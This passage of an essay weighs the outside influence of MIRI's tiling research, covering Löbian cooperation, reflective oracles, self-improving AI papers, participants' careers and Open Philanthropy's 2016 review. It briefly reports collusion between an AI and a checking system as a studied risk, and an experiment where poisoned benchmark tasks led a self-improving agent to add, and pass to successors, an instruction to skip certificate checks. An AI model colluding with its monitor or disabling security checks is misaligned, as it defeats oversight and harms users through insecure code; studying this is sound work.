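for every large *k*, then it also proves φ(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. This works because the proof can treat *k* as a variable. One general argument covers every budget, and applying it to a particular budget costs little more than writing the number down. A budget of a million symbols takes seven digits to write. As *k* grows, the budget outruns the proof, and two limited FairBots cooperate.

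*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both Critch's theorem and the 2014 paper. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses one theorem, going through the FairBot proof in an appendix only to show that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by switching to a different program.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues borrowed much more in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). The group, based at ETH Zürich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and several other institutions, rebuilt the theory of limited provers in one fixed proof system and checked the results in the proof language Lean. They used the bounded Löb theorem to settle several questions that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022, and refuted one of the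 trio's examples.

The result that gets the most attention in the paper doesn't need Löb's theorem. DupocBot is a limited FairBot that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The outcome when the two play each other was an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other. The proof system treats the two actions as interchangeable labels, so the swap also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so CupodBot must be the one that cooperates, and it gets nothing. The same symmetry implies that two CupodBots with large proof-search budgets defect against each other, even though cooperation is their default.

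Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation, which was the goal in 2014, as a danger because it stands for collusion, for example between an AI system and a second system meant to check its work. Real systems rarely see each other's full code, so the researchers let each program act on a probability distribution over possible opponents. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, the ordinary equilibria of the game return and cooperation collapses. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency produced more cooperation. They conclude that it matters how much designers let AI agents know about one another.

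This paper depends on Löbian cooperation for its programs and open problems. It also offers something close to practical safety advice, though its evidence comes from small programs in an artificial game. Nothing in the paper requires an agent that approves a successor, so tiling deserves little credit for it.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Game theorists study a version of the problem of reasoning about an equal. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each assigns probabilities to a list of strategies the other might be following. A player has a "grain of truth" if the other's real strategy is on the list. Without one, a player may never learn what the other is doing, however much evidence comes in.

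A player who weighs up every strategy on a list usually has to be more powerful than any strategy on it, so when two such players meet, neither player's strategy is on the other's list. Making the lists longer doesn't help, because it makes the players more powerful too. From 1997 onwards, game theorists proved that several attractive combinations of properties were impossible. In 2009, Marcus Hutter posed the open problem of finding a large class of strategies with a grain of truth.

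Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano supplied the missing tool, reflective oracles, in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may consult the same oracle while it runs.

A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*, the threshold in the question. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is an error.

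This kind of randomness is familiar from game theory. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick heads or tails at random. Two programs that use a reflective oracle to predict each other and respond as well as they can must reach the same equilibrium.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the open problem. They put on each player's list every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. Such a program can also weigh all these strategies and choose the best response, so the strategy of a player who does this is on the list too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result that such a player has a grain of truth even in a world that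 contains other equally powerful players.

Even with this solution, a player with a grain of truth may fail to learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment. A program can approximate a reflective oracle through guesses that converge on the right answers, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guesses are.

Two papers from 2025 depend on reflective oracles and take the idea further. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* covers every game whose rules a program can compute. When players don't know the game, they learn it by Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper on multi-agent learning, deals with agents that are part of the world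 they predict. It defines a new oracle, which answers questions about an ideal predictor that itself relies on the oracle, and proves that such oracles exist. This second paper is better evidence that the idea has spread, because the first directly continues the 2016 result.

Of the cases of outside use in the record, this is the best sign of counterfactual value. People outside MIRI had posed the problem and had been publishing on it for nearly twenty years, and the solution used a tool that MIRI's researchers had built while studying paradoxes of self-reference.

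Reflective oracles are less closely linked to tiling. They help an agent predict an equally powerful agent, but predicting a successor correctly doesn't give the agent a reason to approve of it. They most resemble the reflection principle from the first workshop, which Christiano also worked on. Both avoid paradox in a similar way, by relaxing their requirements slightly at boundary values. Reflective oracles are therefore a product of the wider research on self-reference, and they don't depend on the Löbian obstacle or on an agent that acts on proofs.

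### What papers on self-improving AI take from tiling

The most likely outside audience for tiling itself is the people who now study AI systems that modify themselves. At least two of their 2026 papers cite work on tiling.

Moser and colleagues, who proved that no automated gate can accept exactly the real improvements, cite the tiling paper and MIRI's work on Vingean reflection under related work. Their proofs use Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem and not Löb's theorem. Kleene's theorem, a classical result, implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code, which lets them build an update that the gate always misjudges.

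Moser and colleagues also discuss gates that accept an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, which is very nearly the tiling agent's situation. Their example is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, ten years before the tiling paper. It rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. They show that any such gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs, but no computer could list every real improvement, because that would sometimes require confirming that the old program runs forever. So even here they explain the over-caution of proof-based agents without the Löbian obstacle. They describe their contribution as translating phenomena like these into the language of machine learning. Reading about tiling may have prompted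 their question, but their paper only mentions it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, come closer to using the concept. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate and evaluate its own workings, and they call this the introspection threshold. They too rely mainly on Kleene's theorem, which they use to obtain a program that simulates its own code for up to *T* steps, scores the result and rewrites itself accordingly.

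The Löbian obstacle may have shaped this design, which requires only approximate trust in a successor over the same *T* steps. But *T* had to be finite anyway, since an unlimited simulation might never end and Kleene's theorem would then not apply. The paper also warns that safety can't rest on such a system's judgement of its own modifications. One might hope to get such a warning from tiling, but the paper derives it from the undecidability of improvement. It recommends MIRI's tiling agents as one of several frameworks for verifying introspective systems, but doesn't apply the framework.

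Surveys provide weaker evidence still. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of self-improvement on Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition of machine learning, and organizes the subject around how systems propose, test and install updates. Neither the definition nor the framework depends on tiling. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three of MIRI's 2015 papers in its bibliography, on Vingean reflection, reflective oracles and the HOL proof checker, but the listing alone doesn't show that the survey used their concepts.

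The Gödel machine is a useful comparison because it was as impractical as the tiling agent, yet engineers evidently adopted it as a reference point. Zhang and colleagues prove an equivalence between their own programs and Schmidhuber's design, and they describe recent systems called the Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Engineers kept the name but dropped the proofs, so one shouldn't make too much of this influence. Still, the tiling agent has had less. The clearest case of a recent paper that depends on tiling is the continuation by Demski and colleagues, who are hardly outsiders.

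### What AI developers do

The outsiders who matter most are the companies that build successor AI systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories. Thirty-one papers are about improving human feedback and 19 are about interpreting the insides of models. None of the categories is agent foundations. The nearest, "safety by design", includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and contains two papers. The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, so it can't show what the companies do today.

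Still, neither Moser and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues identify a developer that uses tiling results to decide whether to accept an AI-built successor. Zhang and colleagues report that people who build self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical estimates and outside benchmarks.

The question behind tiling has meanwhile come up in practice. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. The experimenters gave the system poisoned benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A bad property had tiled,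 and the experimenters found this out by testing the successors. The existing theorems would have helped little, because they apply to agents that act on proofs or maximize a known utility function, and nobody can describe this system in either way.

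## What became of the researchers who took part

Defenders of the tiling research also say that it trained people. If so, it could have helped AI safety even though no developer is known to use its theorems. The 2013 tiling paper had two authors and names ten other workshop participants. To check this claim, the table sorts these twelve people by their main work as of the latest public record.

| Main work | People | Number |
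|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Armstrong, Christiano, Dewey, Fallenstein, Steinhardt, Yudkowsky | 6 |
| Running a company, with part-time safety research | Critch | 1 |
| Machine learning outside AI safety | LaVictoire | 1 |
| Unclear | Bárász, Herreshoff, Taylor, Yuan | 4 |

### Where the twelve went

Christiano has probably had more influence than the others on how companies train AI systems. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board.

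Jacob Steinhardt earned a doctorate at Stanford, worked at OpenAI and became a professor at Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a conference biography. He also runs Transluce, a nonprofit launched in 2024 that builds tools for analysing AI systems. Stuart Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI, which EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes as a company focused on reducing existential risk. Daniel Dewey became a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, which later evaluated MIRI's research. He then received two grants of \$175,000 from his former employer for his own alignment work. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* (2022), which describes the second grant, is the latest dated record of his work.

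Fallenstein, Taylor, Critch and Patrick LaVictoire, four of the ten participants, joined MIRI's research staff in 2014 or 2015. Of these, only Fallenstein is still there, listed on MIRI's *Team* page alongside Yudkowsky. In about 2015 she began the work that grew into MIRI's later engineering programme, an effort to find more transparent alternatives to the usual methods of training AI. MIRI kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell how much the programme drew on her tiling work.

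LaVictoire left academic mathematics for the software company Quixey within five months of the April 2013 workshop. After a few years at MIRI, he returned to industry. The Org's directory entry *Patrick LaVictoire* lists jobs at Lyft, at Apple, and as a machine learning manager at the lender Upstart. According to his own timeline, Critch earned a doctorate in algebraic geometry and spent a year in algorithmic stock trading before working at MIRI and then Berkeley. Since 2022 he has been the full-time chief executive of a company now operating as HealthcareAgents, and Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* says he spends about a day a week on safety research at Berkeley.

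The other four are harder to trace. MIRI last listed Herreshoff at a workshop in 2016 and Mihály Bárász in 2014, and both were at Google at the time. Qiaochu Yuan was at Berkeley in 2014. Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and later did some AI forecasting. People who work in AI safety tend to have public biographies that mention it, so the untraced participants are probably less likely than the others to work in the field.

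On a looser count, nine of the twelve have held a job in AI safety at some point. But Yudkowsky already had one in 2013, and Armstrong and Dewey came from Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute was already studying risks from AI. So the workshops could have brought at most six of the nine into the field.

### What participants say they learned

The most favourable testimony comes from Critch, who scored ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Agent foundations got the highest score, 8 out of 10, for how much it teaches someone thinking about extinction-level risks, because Critch thinks it is the best area for questioning faulty assumptions. It got only 3 for helpfulness in reducing those risks, behind six of the other nine areas.

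Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they cover far more than tiling. His "agent foundations" includes decision theory, game theory and bounded rationality, and his examples come mostly from MIRI and university groups at Duke and Cornell. A student could get much of that education without studying Löb's theorem.

One of Critch's arguments resembles the tiling work. If people run some AI-related operation a million times, then to be even 55 percent sure that no run ends in disaster, they need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one. Fallenstein made a similar calculation in 2013 about a mind that edits itself a billion times. But the arithmetic is elementary, and Critch could have learned it anywhere.

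Critch's research is better evidence than his scores. At MIRI he worked on reasoners with limited computing power and on programs that read each other's code, and he continued the work on programs at Berkeley. That work goes back to the April 2013 workshop, where participants worked on FairBot and related programs. So in his case a workshop topic became a line of research, although the topic was cooperation between programs rather than trust in a successor.

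Jessica Taylor gives a more mixed account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI.) After a master's degree at Stanford, she chose an offer from MIRI over a better-paid one to do machine-learning research at Google. She says she went because AI alignment was important and she could work with smart, ambitious people, and she doesn't mention the 2013 workshop. She counts reflective oracles and logical induction among the best research she has done.

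Most of Taylor's essay is about harm. She describes a severe mental-health crisis in 2017 and links it in large part to the atmosphere around the two organisations. She also says that MIRI, worried about speeding up dangerous AI, told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. That is a serious drawback in a place meant to train people, because junior researchers learn a lot from hearing about the research problems their colleagues are working on.

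None of the twelve appears to have said publicly that the work taught them little. Christiano argued that self-modification didn't deserve priority, which is a different complaint. Their silence is weak evidence, because someone who spent a few weeks on Löb's theorem and then went back to a job at Google has little reason to write about it.

### Later recruits

MIRI's interns and later staff belong in this count only if they had some connection to work on self-reference. Evan Hubinger, for example, attended a July 2018 workshop as a MIRI intern, a year before his paper on inner alignment came out. The workshop was about AI safety in general, so his career is not evidence for the value of the tiling work.

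Sam Eisenstat is a much better example of the written work reaching someone outside the original group, who then added to it. He told a mailing list that four people had met in February 2015 to study papers by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski (Eisenstat 2015, *MIRIxUW workshop report*). They spent most of their time on Christiano's paper about reasoners who don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop three months later and had joined the staff by 2017. He also proved the limited tiling result for agents built on logical inductors. But he had organised the reading himself, so he was already interested.

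Demski's case is similar. After publishing his 2012 method, he went back to other things and made little further progress. At the July 2013 workshop, he and others spent about a day on the paper, and the week's main result extended it. The workshop probably revived an interest he already had, and he is now the person keeping tiling research going.

### Ability and interest came first

These researchers were unusual before MIRI taught them anything. Steinhardt had won a Hertz Fellowship, an award for doctoral students, in 2012 (Hertz Foundation, *Jacob Steinhardt*). Fallenstein had written about updateless decision theory that same year, and LaVictoire had begun the work on cooperating programs that the April workshop improved. Taylor says she had come up with many of the ideas in Yudkowsky's online essays on her own, including the view that Solomonoff's theory of prediction captures how to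 learn from evidence.

Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" in research taste from the people it hired, and that many of its staff "came in with this taste". People selected that way would probably have done well, and cared about AI, without any workshop.

The participant lists don't show that frequent participants were likelier to become safety researchers, as one would expect if the workshops had caused the change. Herreshoff took part in at least seven workshops between 2012 and 2016 and was at Google throughout. Steinhardt is listed at only one, in April 2013, and went on to a career in making machine learning reliable. (He may have attended more, because MIRI names nobody for four larger workshops in 2016.) He and Christiano more likely gained the technical skills their later work needed from their doctorates (Christiano's was in statistical learning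 theory) than from the workshops.

Researchers also missed what they would have learned elsewhere. Taylor turned down a machine-learning job at Google. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on logical induction before joining MIRI, took leave from a doctoral programme in logic, according to The Org's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. Nobody can tell whether two years at Google from 2015 would have made Taylor more useful to AI safety or taken her out of it altogether.

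### What a fair comparison would need

The obvious comparison is with people who nearly attended. In 2013 MIRI invited anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply for the July workshop. It asked people to apply even if they couldn't make the dates, so that it could tell them about later workshops. Applicants who couldn't make the dates would be a very good comparison group, arguably better than people MIRI narrowly rejected, because a scheduling conflict has little to do with talent. MIRI doesn't appear to have published a list of applicants or any record of what became of them.

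Even with such a list, twelve people is very few, and a difference that looks substantial could be due to chance. Suppose nine of twelve participants went into AI safety, compared with six of twelve similar people who stayed away. If the workshop changed nothing and those fifteen people were always going to enter the field, assigning the twelve places by lottery would still have given nine or more of them to future safety researchers about one time in five.

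People who entered AI safety by other routes in the same years would be another comparison group, but in 2013 there were few other routes. Somebody would also have to measure their interest in the subject beforehand. Comparing the participants with other Hertz Fellows, for example, would account for ability but not for the interest that brought the participants to Berkeley.

MIRI's workshop lists allow a crude comparison between topics. Between May and August 2015, MIRI ran six short introductory workshops in Berkeley: three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty, and one on Vingean reflection, the part of the agenda that includes tiling. Each workshop on the first two topics had at least one newcomer who appears on a later list. The first workshop, on decision theory, included both Garrabrant and Eisenstat. The Vingean reflection workshop had seven participants from outside MIRI,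 and only Demski, who had been attending since 2013, appears on a later list.

The workshops had the same organisers, year and format, so the difference may be due to the topic. It could easily be chance, since only six newcomers attended the workshop on Vingean reflection. Returning to Berkeley for another workshop is also a poor measure of a career, and MIRI doesn't explain how people ended up at one workshop instead of another. Still, the lists don't show that tiling was better than neighbouring topics at attracting new researchers, and they are slight evidence that it was worse.

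### A small field and a narrow subject

The best argument for the workshops is that few people worked on AI safety in 2013, and in such a small field, introducing a few capable people to each other can matter a great deal, whatever they talk about. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano were all on MIRI's list for the April workshop, and two years later they produced reflective oracles together. If the workshops brought even one researcher of Christiano's ability into the field a few years early, that might be worth more than all the tiling theorems. But Christiano had already attended the first workshop, and there is no evidence about what he would have done without it.

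But a less isolated subject might have brought together more people. Soares admitted in 2018 that, until its new engineering programme, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". MATS, the training programme where Demski now mentors, covers a much wider range of safety research, and Kidd says in *About* that it has supported 446 researchers. MATS has had a much larger field to draw on, so this figure doesn't show what a broader programme could have done in 2013, but it does show that far more people were eventually willing to train in AI safety than MIRI's methods could have used. Demski can also recruit trainees for tiling through MATS, so a broad programme doesn't have to exclude the narrow subject.

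I would give the workshops some credit for bringing people together and tiling itself very little.

The subject was also so narrow that the people trained in it had few places to work. Critch guessed in 2020 that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, and he saw little growth in the field at universities. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, a commenter on its June newsletter was trying to find the team a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that could receive donations on the team's behalf.

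## What outside reviewers and the researchers themselves concluded

Few people outside MIRI knew agent foundations well enough to judge it, so most outside opinion is informal. The main exception dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It had found MIRI's research unusually hard to evaluate, and it asked experts to review individual results in detail.

### How the 2016 review worked

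MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. The fifth, and the only one close to tiling, was Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on a proof checker that reasons about its own logic.

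Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, and two researchers who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Each paper got two outside reviews, except Fallenstein and Kumar's, which got one because so few people had the right background. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

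Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. At the end, the advisers and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

The outside reviewers had to judge how novel each paper was, whether its argument held up, and how much it clarified how to reason well with limited time. They also had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. That estimate is close to a judgment of counterfactual value, which makes the review more useful here than ordinary peer review would be.

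### What the reviewers thought

In Open Philanthropy's summary, reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially better.

The advisers generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe, though some thought that versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all come from deep learning, so that scenario now looks like the actual one.

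Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got a much better review than the rest. The outside reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called it an important milestone towards formally analysing systems that partly understand themselves. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project right away, and that universities could train only a few more each year. But the reviewer also noted that the paper contained no worked example of a program updating itself, and apparently no program for checking proofs inside the logic, which the intended use would need.

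The two advisers who reviewed the paper admired it too, but both doubted that the problem would matter in practice. One called it a meaningful step forward and rated it about as promising as other proposed safety research. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual. This adviser expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. The adviser also thought that if AI did turn out to work by proving theorems, there would probably be more time and easier ways around the obstacle.

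In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule of thumb probably won't work well either. Somebody designing a system that reasons about itself would therefore want to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. This answer is reasonable if the system's rules of thumb approximate something like logical reasoning, but part of the adviser's doubt was about whether they would.

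The other two published papers fared worse, including on whether somebody else could have written them. One outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. But both said that its particular problem or results were new. Soares described easy results that nobody else had looked for as low-hanging fruit on strange branches. The value of such results depends on their use, and neither reviewer saw much use for these.

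Two advisers reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, and Open Philanthropy published one of the reviews, which came close to judging the paper as deconfusion. The adviser reasoned that because MIRI didn't regard the paper's standard as the final account of good reasoning, the paper's value had to lie in conceptual insight or in tools for later work. The adviser wasn't optimistic about either, and guessed that much other work in mathematical logic would be about equally useful. But the adviser thought something more exciting might come from MIRI's difficulty in reconciling this standard with the one in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Logical induction reconciled the two standards the same year.

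The comparison with a graduate student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. One commenter wrote that if a bright student had gone off alone to work on AI safety and come back with what MIRI had, that would be cause for delight. The commenter suspected that the reviewers had measured the difficulty of the theorems and ignored the value of the theory. One of the reviewers answered that they cared a lot about theory. Several of their criticisms questioned whether MIRI's definitions captured the problem that motivated them, and after rereading the reviews the commenter largely agreed. The remaining disagreement was over how to treat research whose value the researchers can't explain clearly. The commenter gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy took the lack of a clear explanation as a sign that the research might not have much value.

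### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that the outside reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, but neither was much impressed |
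| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the main proof, and the other saw little new |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only reviewer praised it highly |

Soares was roughly right about *Inductive Coherence* and too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which he expected most reviewers not to understand. He correctly predicted that people would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring standard simplifications. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, but one reviewer did not accept the proofs as they stood.

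MIRI made a broader prediction as well. It said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence. Suppose that reviewers fail to be impressed by 80 percent of valuable papers and 95 percent of worthless ones. The 80 percent is the chance Soares gave that a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* would not call it good, and the 95 percent is invented for illustration. Somebody who starts out undecided should then respond to a lukewarm review by lowering the probability that the paper is valuable only slightly, from 50 percent to 46 percent:

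$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46$$

On the same figures, an enthusiastic review would raise the probability to 80 percent. Several lukewarm reviews would still be stronger evidence together than one alone, though less so if the reviewers shared a blind spot.

This defence would work equally well for worthless research. It is also hard to reconcile with the deconfusion argument, in which understanding is hard to reach but easy to pass on. In his comments on the reviews, Soares wrote that it is really difficult to convey the reasoning behind a half-formed mathematical intuition. He meant the intuitions that had led MIRI to choose these problems, so he could consistently say that the finished concepts would be easier to share. But his comment implies that in 2016 MIRI could not yet show an intelligent and patient outsider why these were the right problems,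 even with 100 hours.

### What the review could not test

Open Philanthropy asked only for recent results, so the reviewers did not assess the 2013 tiling paper or the original κ method. It also wanted work by newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute. One of Fallenstein and Kumar's reviewers declined to count their version of the κ idea as a contribution because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. The review is therefore direct evidence about one paper in the tiling tradition and only indirect evidence about the rest.

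The omission of the grain-of-truth paper, which used reflective oracles to solve an open problem in game theory, is more surprising. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, so the grain-of-truth paper made his list of MIRI's five best recent results. Open Philanthropy counted those two separately and didn't review the grain-of-truth paper. Soares gave it at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside review, higher than for any paper in the table. It later became the best example of outsiders building on MIRI's results about self-reference, so a review that included it might well have been more favorable.

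The advisers also had prior connections to MIRI. The 2013 tiling paper names twelve authors and workshop participants, including Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey, and Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. Open Philanthropy gave Christiano's collaborations as another reason for avoiding older work. It also reported that he tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the alignment problem best. Friendship with the researchers could also explain his optimism.

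If these ties biased the review, they probably biased it in MIRI's favour, which makes its sceptical conclusion more credible. But Christiano was also developing a rival approach to AI safety, and Dewey drew heavily on it when comparing MIRI's research with the alternatives, so that comparison may be biased against MIRI. Open Philanthropy kept the outside reviewers anonymous, so nobody else can check their independence.

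There was also no control group, because reviewers did not read papers from other young AI safety groups with the source hidden. The comparison with a graduate student was a substitute, and it depended on the advisers' memories of what graduate students produce.

### Why the grant grew

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave \$500,000 instead and wrote that it remained unconvinced of the research's value despite "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for it.

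Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making a grant had little to do with the reviewed papers. It credited MIRI with an early and detailed description of the problem of giving AI the right values, and thought a grant would bring more people and more varied ideas into a neglected field. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also worried that its own judgement was wrong, since very few people were qualified to assess the work and traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

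In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The decision came sooner than planned, and Open Philanthropy attributed it largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

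By the earlier arithmetic, one favorable review could outweigh several indifferent ones, but only if Open Philanthropy would have asked that reviewer anyway. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it asked. If it had asked ten researchers about a worthless result, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of liking it, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would.

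Its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Such a chance can justify a grant when the possible benefit is large enough, even if the research will probably produce nothing of value. The judgement was also about logical induction and MIRI as an organisation. Since logical induction owed little to tiling, the larger grant is almost no evidence about tiling.

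### Dewey's estimates and MIRI's replies

Dewey set out his own view of agent foundations in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry if they don't understand how an advanced AI system makes decisions. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide that understanding.

He estimated about a 20 percent chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help people build safe AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 percent to account for the other research people would actually do, and considered the lower figure the relevant one for decisions. Both estimates are conditional on the research reaching a high level of maturity, so the chance that MIRI's research would end up helping was lower still.

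Dewey looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system, and found none. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also expected that more AI researchers would have been enthusiastic about agent foundations if it were good basic science.

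He himself raised the best objection to this last point, which is that professional philosophers had also largely ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was an important advance. AI researchers might be making the same mistake about agent foundations. He thought this less likely, because he knew of a few philosophers who had examined the decision theory seriously and admired it, while agent foundations in general had few such admirers. Academic AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, so MIRI's unusual style couldn't fully explain the lack of interest.

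The step from 20 to 10 percent depends on an alternative approach that Dewey took mainly from Christiano's writing. Developers would train an AI system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when it was unsure. If people would endorse every step of its reasoning, it would be hard for the system to reach a disastrous decision. Dewey thought that if this worked, agent foundations would have little to add. He admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose and that hardly anyone had worked on it.

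Dewey also thought that most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants would come from producing more people who understood both machine learning and its risks. He thought agent foundations did this worse than other safety research because so few AI researchers were interested in it. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so a grant would make more of a difference. He wanted to keep the research going at about its existing size, which he thought was enough to show whether he had underestimated it, and had mixed feelings about funding its growth.

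Soares replied that he did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about early design decisions that look small but are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miss the marker can run on into other parts of memory, and attackers still exploit the resulting flaws. Soares thought that a better understanding of reasoning would help AI designers avoid similar mistakes.

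He also disputed the significance of AIXI, which he said had little influence because it mostly combined ideas people were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's research with the basic theories of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, which engineers use. Dewey asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. MIRI answered that it didn't expect research problems to match failures in a simple way, and that a better general understanding would help with many failures at once. This fits the deconfusion argument, but it makes the claim very hard to check, because no particular failure would count for or against it.

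Soares had earlier attributed most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to two disagreements. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI system people build first. Later events bear mostly on the second claim.

### What MIRI thought it had achieved, and what it gave up

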